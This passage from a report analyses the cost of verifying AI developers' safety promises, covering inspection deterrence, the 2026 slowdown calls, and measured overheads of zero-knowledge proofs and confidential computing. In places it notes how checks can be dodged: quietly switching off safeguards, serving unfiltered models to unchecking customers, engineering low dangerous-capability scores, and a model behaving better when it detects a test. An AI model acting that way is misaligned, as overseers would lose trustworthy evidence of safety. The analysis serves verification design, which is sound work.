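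The 13-fold figure is an average over benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and individual trends differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in just under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent. At that rate, falling costs would offset a 10% overhead in about a week. Most of the general decline comes from better models and software, since Roodman and Bye find that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing power is. Cheaper computing power alone would take about 12 weeks to offset the same overhead.

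### Overhead beside a developer's margins

A developer also has to pay for the extra computation. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how much it can afford. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's list of recent findings, *Our latest work*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

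A 3% overhead on all that spending would have cost about $300 million and raised the operating loss by half. A 10% overhead would have cost $1 billion and nearly tripled the loss. If proofs made every computation 250 times as expensive, the quarter's bill would have been about $2.5 trillion, which no company could pay. Applying the same proofs to one computation in 10,000 would add only about 2.5% to the bill, so the cost depends as much on the share of computations checked as on the overhead of each check.

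A small overhead may be easier to bear than the comparison with profit suggests. Three hundred million dollars is less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter, so a price rise of less than 2% would cover it if customers stayed. They are more likely to stay if every developer bears the same overhead and raises its prices too. A developer acting alone would have to absorb the cost or find customers willing to pay for proof.

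The cost could be higher than the accounts suggest for a developer that is short of chips. If it sells every answer its machines can produce, a 3% overhead on serving leaves it with 2.9% fewer answers to sell. On revenue of $17 billion, that would mean almost $500 million in lost sales. But many checks would apply only to some models or some stages of the work, and would cost correspondingly less.

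### When inspection deters cheating

A developer could also promise to run a check and then quietly switch it off. Whether this pays depends on the chance of being caught and on what happens next. Suppose a breach gains the developer *G*. An inspector visits with probability *p*, finds the breach with probability *d*, and a penalty *F* follows. A developer that cares only about its average profit has no reason to cheat if

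*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*.

With a gain of $100 million, a penalty of $2 billion and a 90% chance that an inspection finds the breach, *p* has to be at least 100 / (0.9 × 2,000), or about 5.6%. An inspector could visit one data centre in 18, chosen at random, and still remove the incentive to cheat, as long as the developer cannot predict which one. A large penalty therefore makes infrequent, cheaper inspection sufficient. If the penalty fell to $200 million, the inspector would have to visit more than half the sites.

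Reducing a check's overhead lowers the bill for honest developers and also the amount of inspection needed, because cheating gains a developer less. A company with Anthropic's computing bill would save about $300 million a quarter by secretly dropping a check with a 3% overhead across all its work, and deterring it would take a 17% chance of inspection each quarter. If engineers cut the overhead to 0.3%, the saving would be $30 million and a 1.7% chance would be enough.

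Competition increases what a developer gains by skipping precautions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share the market in proportion to their speed, but a careless developer that is found out earns nothing because customers reject its products. If it is 10% faster than its careful rival and isn't found out, it takes 52% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside the money it saves on precautions, a 4.5% chance of exposure cancels that gain. The model also has a final prize, which two careful developers split because they finish together. If a careless developer could take the whole prize by finishing slightly earlier, and would lose it if found out, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 50% to cancel the gain.

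Inspection cannot make up for a penalty that is too small. If a breach gains the developer $100 million and an inspection has a 90% chance of detecting it, inspecting every site deters the breach only if the penalty is above $111 million. Voluntary pledges usually carry no fine, so the penalty is whatever business, staff and goodwill the developer loses when a breach becomes public. If exposure cost a company with Anthropic's revenue 1% of one quarter's sales, or $170 million, the chance of inspection would have to be about 65% to deter a breach, and if the company lost no sales, no amount of inspection would be enough.

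Amodei compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The political scientist David Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator with the right to publish does create some penalty, since bad findings can drive away customers and provoke legislators. But nobody knows in advance how large that penalty will be, and it may be smallest when the developer's product is far better than the alternatives.

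The condition also simplifies how penalties work. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a very large fine may deter a start-up less than the condition implies. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused 1% of the honest developers they visited, a $2 billion penalty and a 5.6% inspection rate would cost each honest developer about $1.1 million on average. Developers could afford that average, but few boards would accept even a small chance of an undeserved $2 billion fine without a right of appeal.

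### When transparency itself does harm

A developer may refuse inspection even when it is cheap and the developer has nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), explains a similar refusal among states. A state will limit its weapons only if monitoring can assure it that the other side is complying, but the same monitoring may reveal where its own weapons are and how to defeat them. The two sides can agree only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to expose cheating but too little to endanger the state that accepts it. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

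Agreements are easier when inspectors can count what is being limited without learning much else. Under the 1972 SALT agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which each could count with its own satellites. Amodei has used missile limits as an analogy for a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The analogy is weak on this point because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot see whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. A check therefore has to reach inside the building, where it could expose secrets.

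The trade-off between detection and secrecy is harsher for AI than for missiles in one respect, because copying a model's weights gives someone the model itself, while learning a missile's location doesn't give an inspector the missile. Inspectors can also leak training methods from memory. Suppose an agreement is worth $500 million to a developer, and a leak would cost it $50 billion. The developer can accept an inspection with a 0.5% chance of a leak, for an expected loss of $250 million. It can't accept a more intrusive inspection with a 2% chance, for an expected loss of $1 billion, even if that inspection is better at detecting violations.

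AI developers can ease the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets in ways that Coe and Vaynman's states could not. Zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing can keep the weights hidden from the verifier. Two companies in the same country can also hire a neutral inspector under a confidentiality agreement and sue if the inspector breaks it, while rival states have no court that can reliably enforce its judgments against them. The trade-off should therefore be mildest between developers under one government and most severe between the United States and China, where each side might use what it learned to sabotage the other as well as to copy it.

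Even with cryptography, a verifier looking for undeclared training needs a list of data centres. A record of how much computing power went into training also gives rivals some information about the next model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, such knowledge can make a race between bitter rivals more dangerous, even if nobody steals anything.

### The September 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

In 2026, the leading developers explicitly distinguished the burden of slowing down alone from that of slowing down together. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a letter calling for government help with an AI slowdown. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone without risking ground to less cautious rivals. They said the developers wanted rules that bound everyone at once, with a way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

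On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators access close to that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged the shift towards safety would have a cost.

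Most of this support was for a slowdown in which others also took part. A promise to slow down if rivals do is reasonable for a developer that fears being left behind, but it requires nothing until the rivals act, so even a developer that doesn't mean it can sign. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their proposal as a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. In the race models, however, even a sincere developer may refuse because it is unwilling to accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than Sacks implied, while a developer that did slow down alone would give stronger evidence that it was sincere.

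Conditional promises also need a condition that everyone can check. If no one can tell whether OpenAI has slowed down, Anthropic can keep going and say the condition has not been met, and OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic. Amodei called the outside evaluators the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable. They could confirm that each company had slowed, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure speed.

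Competition law may be another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety with each other. The European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004 (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety, and promised to match the access Anthropic gives evaluators.

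By November the companies' positions had moved a little. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry. The six-week training delay was also unilateral, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety than its support for a joint slowdown is.

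Developers could still bear more overhead by slowing down together than by slowing down alone. Under the 13-fold formula, a developer three months ahead of its nearest American rival can bear an overhead of about 90% before it loses its lead. If all the American developers shared the overhead and were six months ahead of the nearest Chinese one, their costs could rise to 3.6 times the original level before they lost their lead. Amodei accepts a limit of this kind, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. To slow down further, they would need an agreement with China, and the conflict between transparency and security is hardest to resolve in that case.

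## Measured cost of zero-knowledge proofs of model outputs

Zero-knowledge proofs keep a developer's weights hidden, but they require a lot of computing. Proving a language model's output has taken about 24 to 1,000 times as long as running the model, according to published figures collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. By late 2026, a developer could afford to prove a test result, but proving every answer it sold was still far too expensive.

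### From a prompt to a proof

A language model turns a prompt into an answer through a long series of matrix multiplications with non-linear steps between them. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built the first proof system designed for such models, *zkLLM*, and most later systems for large models use similar building blocks.

The developer first fixes the weights with a cryptographic commitment, once for each model. For the version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights, this took Sun and colleagues 16 minutes and produced an 11 MB file to publish. When a prompt arrives, the prover runs the model, keeps the intermediate results and proves that each step follows from the one before.

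It uses the sumcheck protocol for the matrix products, which reduces a very long addition to a few short checks. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum, and the prover can combine all the entries into a single larger sum. Suppose, for example, that the prover claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 3*xy* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The prover adds up over *y* and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 8 + *x*. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 17, picks a random number, say 10, and computes *g*(10) = 18. The prover now has to show that *f*(10, 0) + *f*(10, 1) = 18, so it sends *h*(*y*) = 32*y* − 7, which is *f* with *x* set to 10. The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 18 and picks another random number, say 4. Finally, the prover uses the data it fixed in advance to show that *f*(10, 4) equals *h*(4), which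 is 121.

A prover that falsely claimed a total of 20 would have to send a different line in place of 8 + *x*. Two different lines cross at most once, so unless the verifier happens to pick the crossing point, the false claim passes into the next round and eventually contradicts the fixed data. Real systems work modulo a prime and draw the random numbers from a range so large that a cheating prover has no realistic chance of success. Each round halves the problem, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

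Non-linear steps such as exponentials are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. The two sides therefore agree on a table of valid input and output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Sun and colleagues do this with an identity between fractions. If the table holds the entries 1, 2 and 3, and the model used 2, 2 and 3, then

1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3) = 0/(*X* + 1) + 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3).

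Each numerator on the right is the number of times the model used that entry. If the model had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(*X* + 5), which no counts on the right could match. The verifier tests the equation at one random value of *X*.

Softmax, the step that turns a row of scores into shares adding up to 1, is harder to handle because each share depends on the whole row, and no table could list every possible row. Sun and colleagues split each score into five pieces and use a table of 65,536 entries for each piece. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. They also check that the shares in each row add up to 1.

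All these steps end in claims about particular values of the weights and intermediate results. To support each claim, the prover opens a cryptographic commitment by revealing or proving the value and showing that it matches the published fingerprint. In most systems the verifier does not have to be present, because the prover generates the "random" questions by hashing everything it has sent so far. This stops the prover from choosing convenient questions and leaves a file that anyone can check later.

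### Why proving is slow and checking is fast

AI chips are fast partly because they multiply short numbers of 8 or 16 bits. Provers instead work with whole numbers modulo a prime, which are 31 to 64 bits long in recent systems and about 256 bits in many others. Floating-point calculations, the usual kind in AI, are much slower to prove because the proof must also cover the rounding of every result. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimate that proving the main matrix products of a 14-billion-parameter model in floating point would take about 67 days for a single token (a word or part of a word). Using whole numbers, they measured 95 seconds for one of the model's 48 blocks, which comes to about 76 minutes for all of them.

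The prover also has to account for everything the model computed along the way. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion table lookups for a 32-billion-parameter model reading 16,384 tokens. These do not fit in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) or its host computer, so Solberg's prover goes through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it cannot store.

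The verifier does much less work than the prover, since doubling the length of a sum adds only one round. For the larger LLaMA-2 model, Sun and colleagues needed 803 seconds to prove a run of 2,048 tokens and 4 seconds to check the 188 kB proof. Other designs produce proofs that take longer to check. In Chen, Tang and Kang's *ZKTorch* (2025), a proof covering one token in a 7-billion-parameter model took 100 seconds to check.

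The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, so for a developer's promise to be honest, the developer has to serve that version and evaluators have to test it. Solberg's whole-number version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss in practical performance may be small. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test.

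Careless rounding can ruin a model, however. Most of the nine models Yoon and colleagues tested performed acceptably with 8-bit weights, but 8-bit intermediate values raised perplexity more than tenfold in most of them. Yoon and colleagues fixed the rounding scale in advance, whereas Solberg adjusts it row by row, which may explain why 8-bit matrix products did far less harm in *Sable*. Lookup tables can also be too coarse. At one step in a 7-billion-parameter model, a table of 65,536 entries had to cover inputs from 0 to about 65,000, and it treated 66% of them as zero. This made the model useless until Yoon and colleagues gave that type of step a table 256 times as large. Using such large tables everywhere would slow proving. When they enlarged two types of table in the much smaller GPT-2, the proof took 2.6 times as long.

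### Six provers on two servers

Most published figures come from the people who built the prover, and each team uses its own model and machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) is useful because it reports its own tests of six provers, run on one server with 40 GB Nvidia A100 GPUs and another with an 80 GB A100. Four of the provers, zkLLM, ZKTorch, Expander and DeepProve (presented in the 2026 paper *DeepProve* by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues), prove ordinary model runs or parts of them. The other two, VeriLoRA and VeriDP, prove training steps.

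| Prover | What it proved | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens | A100, 40 GB | 33.6 seconds |
| zkLLM | The same layer, 2,048 tokens | A100, 40 GB | 47.8 seconds |
| DeepProve | All of Gemma 3 (270 million parameters), 64 tokens | A100, 80 GB | 4.5 minutes |
| DeepProve | The same model, 1,024 tokens | A100, 80 GB | 21 minutes |
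| Expander | One transformer block | CPU | 9 to 14 seconds |
| ZKTorch | Part of one block | CPU | 6.7 minutes |

In the two zkLLM results, proving a single layer took 341 and 249 times as long as running it normally. The researchers estimate that proving all 32 layers at 2,048 tokens would take about 25.5 minutes. The ratio falls with longer inputs because the normal run time grows faster than the proving time. Doubling the input nearly doubled the normal run time, from about 0.10 to 0.19 seconds (calculated by dividing the proving times by the ratios), but increased the proving time by only 42%.

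The step that took the most time differed between provers. In zkLLM, opening the cryptographic commitments took the largest share at 1,024 tokens (36%), but at 2,048 tokens recomputing the model in the prover's arithmetic took more (44%). Sumchecks took at least 80% of the time in Expander, and making commitments took 56% in ZKTorch. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a prover for auditing trained models, softmax took 56 to 64%.

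Engineers therefore cannot count on one breakthrough to make proofs fast. The researchers made four changes to zkLLM that should each have helped, but the total time fell only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0 because some of the changes slowed the prover on that machine. They also describe a GPU system that sped up sumchecks eightfold but whole proofs by only 1.3 to 1.6 times. Special-purpose chips may eventually do better, but only 3 of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed were tested on a neural network, and none of those networks was a language model.

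Whether a proof was possible often depended on memory. DeepProve could not start on the 40 GB GPU, and with 1,024 tokens it needed 260 GB of RAM for a model with only 270 million parameters. The researchers' attempts to run it on a 7-billion-parameter model all failed.

They also found a flaw that matters more to an outsider than speed. The reworked public code for zkLLM did not tie the values of the weights to the claim, so somebody could change the weights and the proof would still pass. The flaw was in that code, not the mathematics, but a customer relying on it would have learned nothing about which model had run. A developer's proof software therefore needs its own audit before outsiders should trust its proofs.

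### How far the cost has fallen

In August 2026 the start-up Attestable reported proving outputs of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the test used a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, the longest the prover supported, and rounded the numbers in matrix products to 8 bits. Attestable called these alpha results and expected substantial improvement. Checking a proof took between 0.16 and 0.65 seconds.

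Two other systems from 2026 reach similar speeds. Solberg's prover handled 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, or about 44 tokens a second. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100. FlashProve was built for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token.

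The table compares these systems with earlier ones, including the prover from *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun et al.). The last column shows the time per token divided by the number of parameters each token uses, to roughly adjust for model size.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds per token | Seconds per token per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | One A100 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
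| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | 0.68 | 5.5 |
| ZKTorch (2025) | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | CPU server | 2,645 | 380 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | CPU server | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion in use | One H100 | 0.009 | 0.0006 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 | 0.0007 |

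From top to bottom, the last column rises more than ten-thousandfold and then falls by even more. This is not a single trend, mostly because the systems differ in what they do and where they run. ZKTorch processed only one token, so its per-token figure includes all the overhead that does not depend on length, and it ran on a CPU server, which is slower than a GPU. Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines, compared with 174 on one, which increases speed but does not necessarily reduce cost. noze similarly warns about comparing Attestable's result with an earlier figure of 150 seconds a token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core.

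The fairest comparison is between large models on single GPUs. Solberg calculates that zkLLM took 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token as *Sable* does. Some of this gain comes from a newer chip, and some from using proofs that are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model completely. The system is therefore suitable when the weights are already public or the auditor is allowed to see them.

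FlashProve hides the weights, but its cryptographic commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or roughly 13 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

The proofs also establish different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single most likely next token after a given text. It does not check random sampling or detect whether someone has cut a reply short. A proof from *Sable* covers every token of the reply, the stopping rule and the random sampling. A developer that promised to serve the tested model "with these settings" would need a proof with this fuller coverage, even if it cost more.

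According to noze, Attestable had not named its proof system as of August, so outsiders could not work out how hard it would be to forge a proof. Until they can, a customer has to trust the company that wrote the prover, even though the proof should make that trust unnecessary.

### The price of a million proved tokens

At 0.39 seconds a token, zkLLM would need about 109 hours on an A100 to prove a million tokens. At 53 tokens a second, Attestable's prover would need about 5.2 hours on an H100. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which implies a GPU rental rate of about $2.50 an hour. The table applies that rate to all the systems for simplicity, although rents differ between chips. If an H100 cost twice as much to rent, the costs listed for Attestable and FlashProve would double.

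| System | GPU-hours per million tokens | Cost at $2.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 109 | $270 |
| Sable | 6.3 | $16 |
| Attestable | 5.2 | $13 |
| FlashProve | 2.5 | $6 |
| Running Sable's model without a proof | 0.13 to 0.15 | 31 to 38 cents |

The last row follows from Solberg's finding that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens for this model would have to charge almost $17 to keep the same profit on each sale. Few customers would pay that for ordinary work, though a bank or a court might pay it for an answer that somebody could later dispute.

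The overhead can be even higher for mixture-of-experts models, which companies use widely because they are cheap to run. Solberg's prover took 84.7 seconds for a model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, and 121.8 seconds for a related model that uses all 32 billion of its parameters. The first proof took 70% as long as the second, although the model used about a tenth as many parameters. Designs that never read the unused parameters, such as the one in *FlashProve-Next*, should reduce this extra overhead.

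An overhead of 41 to 50 times is far more than a developer in a race could accept on all its work. Adding it to all of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost more than $400 billion. At the 13-fold rate, the overhead is equivalent to a delay of about a year and a half, much longer than the lead any top developer claims. Provers would have to become about 1,500 times faster, relative to the models they check, to bring the overhead down to 3%.

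### Which uses can wait for a proof

Extra machines can shorten the wait for a proof without making it cheaper. Proving several texts in a batch can make each proof cheaper but lengthen the wait. FlashProve reaches 111 tokens a second by proving 24 texts of 1,024 tokens together, so if the whole batch finishes at once, each customer waits about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. Attestable's prover would take about five minutes to prove one 16,000-token sequence.

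Proving time grows faster than the length of the text, because a model's attention step compares every token with the ones before it. Solberg's prover took 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 398 seconds for one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total. The outputs of an AI agent that works for hours and reads hundreds of thousands of tokens would be much harder to prove than those of a short chat.

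Most customers would not have to wait for the proof, since the provider can send the answer immediately and the proof later. This is good enough when the purpose is to keep a record. A regulator checking last month's answers, or a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped the model, loses little by waiting an hour.

A late proof is less useful when someone has to act on the answer at once. If an AI system controls a power grid or places trades, then before each action the operator may need to know that the right model chose it. Delay causes the same difficulty for a developer that promises to keep safeguards on. The developer could hold back every answer until it had proved that its safety filter ran, but customers would wait minutes for each reply. If it sends the answers first, the proofs can expose a missing filter only after users have received what the filter should have blocked.

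Checking a proof is rarely the bottleneck, but the proofs can be inconveniently large. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Attestable's proofs are between 4 and 8 MiB. A provider that kept a 5 MiB proof for each of a million daily answers would need about 5 terabytes of new storage every day.

### Proving an evaluation score

Zero-knowledge proofs are much better suited to evaluations than to everyday service, because a test has a fixed number of questions and nobody needs the result within seconds. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can prove a model's score without revealing the model's weights. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange of messages with the verifier. The developer fixes the weights with a cryptographic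 commitment, proves the model's output on each item in a public dataset and combines the proofs into a certificate. Anyone can then check that the model matching that commitment achieved the stated accuracy or fairness score.

Proving a model's answers on a question-and-answer test costs little at 2026 speeds. Consider a test of 1,000 questions, where each question and its answer total 4,096 tokens. Attestable's prover handles batches of four such sequences at 77 tokens a second, so proving the whole test would take about 15 hours on one H100 and cost less than $40 at $2.50 an hour. Even ten times that amount would be negligible for a leading developer. Tests of agents on long tasks would cost far more, and many would exceed the 16,000 tokens that Attestable supported.

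The certificate also ties the score to the same fingerprint as later answers. A valid proof does not by itself show that a capable model ran. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes an attack in which a provider keeps a model's size and structure but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller model. The proof still passes because the provider did run the weights it had committed to. A good score on a demanding test, tied to the same fingerprint, would make this fraud much harder.

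South and colleagues' method verifies only the calculation of a score, so the score's value as evidence of safety still depends on the test. The test may cover the wrong dangers, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

A proved high score is informative if the model had not seen the answers, because a developer cannot easily make a weak model answer hard science questions correctly. But many safety promises rest on low scores, for example on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. A developer can get a low score by giving the model poor instructions or no tools, and the proof will still be valid. An outsider therefore needs to know who chose the instructions and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities.

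An evaluator could stop a developer from training on the questions by keeping them secret until the developer has fixed the weights, but it would then need new questions for the next model. Questions about dangerous knowledge may have to stay secret permanently. *Attestable Audits*, a project by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues that is unrelated to the start-up, instead runs the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment to keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer.

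## Measured overhead and price of confidential computing

Running a model in protected hardware adds far less overhead than generating a zero-knowledge proof of its output. In tests published in 2026, protection reduced the throughput of well-configured servers by 1 to 3%, whereas a proof multiplies the computation by 40 or more. A developer could afford to protect every answer it sells, but outsiders would have to trust the companies that make the chips.

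### How a protected run works

A protected environment for a language model has to cover both the central processor (CPU), which handles requests, and the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the two work together in a machine with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs.

The machine's operator, often a cloud company, first starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a real one. The Intel processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the operator never holds and computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The GPU starts in its own protected mode. Both chips then produce signed attestations, the processor's for the loaded software and the GPU's for itself. An outsider checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and Nvidia and that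 the fingerprint matches software the outsider already trusts. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection to the processor only after the attestations pass.

The outsider also needs a way to send secrets that only this software can read. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built for safety tests, the protected software creates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in its attestation. The developer uses that key to send the weights, and a customer can use a similar key to send a prompt. The private key never leaves the protected environment. While the model runs, the chips encrypt all data passing between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs, and stop the operator from reading the model or the prompts in memory.

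### What an attestation covers

An attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, but it is not evidence that the software is free of bugs or that the model is safe.

Even identifying the model takes an extra step. The processor fingerprints the software at launch, but the weights are usually loaded afterwards because they are so large. Schnabl and colleagues' software therefore hashes the weights as they load, stops if the hash differs from that of the audited model, and includes the hash in a new attestation. A developer that promises to serve the model it tested would need something similar, because the launch attestation identifies the server program but not the model.

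A fingerprint is also meaningless to anyone who doesn't know which software it belongs to. The usual remedy is to publish the source code and exact build instructions, so that outsiders can build the program and compare fingerprints. Somebody still has to read the code, and how much there is to read depends on the design. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of protection on Intel processors. SGX protects a single program with a thin layer of supporting software. TDX, which Asad and Grunseid used, protects a whole virtual machine. Developers find TDX much easier because their ordinary software runs unchanged, but a verifier then has to trust an entire operating system, which means more code to read.

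AI companies update their serving software often, and each update adds to the verifier's work. Any change to a driver, server program or filter changes the fingerprint, and customers can't rely on the new version until somebody has inspected it.

Attestation suits promises about safeguards better than a proof that arrives minutes after each answer. If the attested software includes the safety filter, the customer can confirm this before sending a prompt. But a developer could run attested servers for customers who check and ordinary servers, without the filter, for those who don't. Because an attestation covers only the machine that produces it, the developer would also have to account for all its other machines to show that the filter screened every answer.

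### The B200 tests

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload once with protection on and once with it off, on the same machine and with nothing else changed. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting a low overhead. But they publish their unfavourable results, along with the models and software versions they used, which would help a sceptic repeat the tests.

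Most of the results are reported as losses of throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces per second. Large losses understate the overhead, because a server that loses 39% of its throughput needs 64% more machine time to do the same work. The table gives both the throughput loss and the extra machine time, calculated from the reported speeds and step times.

| Workload on B200s | Loss of throughput | Extra machine time |
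|---|---|---|
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, modified software | at most 0.6% | at most 0.6% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | 2.8 to 3.6% | 2.9 to 3.7% |
| The same, with answers of only 256 tokens | 14% | 17% |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% | 52 to 64% |
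| Training a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs | 10% | 11% |
| Training a dense model on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 12% | 13% |
| The same, with 8-bit numbers | 19% | 24% |

The paper's headline range for training overhead, 10 to 13%, leaves out the last row. With AI costs falling 13-fold a year, a 13% overhead is equivalent to a delay of about two and a half weeks, and a 24% overhead to a month.

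The GPUs do arithmetic about as fast with protection as without it. Nearly all the overhead arises when data or instructions leave a chip, because they are encrypted at that point.

Some of the overhead comes from submitting work to the GPU. The processor sends it a stream of small jobs, and submitting each one takes about 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing, compared with 3.5 without. In one test, the server submitted about 185 jobs each time it produced the next token for a batch of eight requests. The extra 12 microseconds per job add up to about 2.3 milliseconds, which matches the measured rise in the time for this step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this overhead by recording a sequence of jobs once and having the GPU replay it with a single instruction. In a simplified test program, recording the whole sequence cut the extra time from 141% to 4%.

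The very high overheads in the table have a related cause. An ordinary server copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. With protection on, standard software makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish, so in one test the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread within the serving program, which almost eliminated the loss on a single GPU, though it was still 6.5% in the worst of ten combinations of prompt and answer length. When they wrote, the common serving programs did not yet include this change by default.

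### Why traffic between GPUs costs the most

Better software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Large models often need several GPUs, and a common way to divide the work is to give each GPU a slice of every matrix. The GPUs then have to exchange their partial results and add them up at each layer. Encryption reduces the speed of the links by about 10 to 18% and makes small transfers take about four times as long.

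The effect on a user's request depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. A model processes many tokens at once while reading a prompt, and the GPUs exchange so much data that the links between them become the bottleneck. It then writes the answer one token at a time, with smaller exchanges that mostly fit into time the GPUs would have spent waiting for memory anyway. With a 1,024-token prompt, the performance loss fell from 14% for a 256-token answer to about 1% for a 2,048-token answer.

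A safety filter that processes a whole conversation and returns a one-word verdict has a long input and almost no output, so this pattern would put its overhead at the high end of the range if it ran across several GPUs. A filter small enough to fit on one GPU would avoid the problem.

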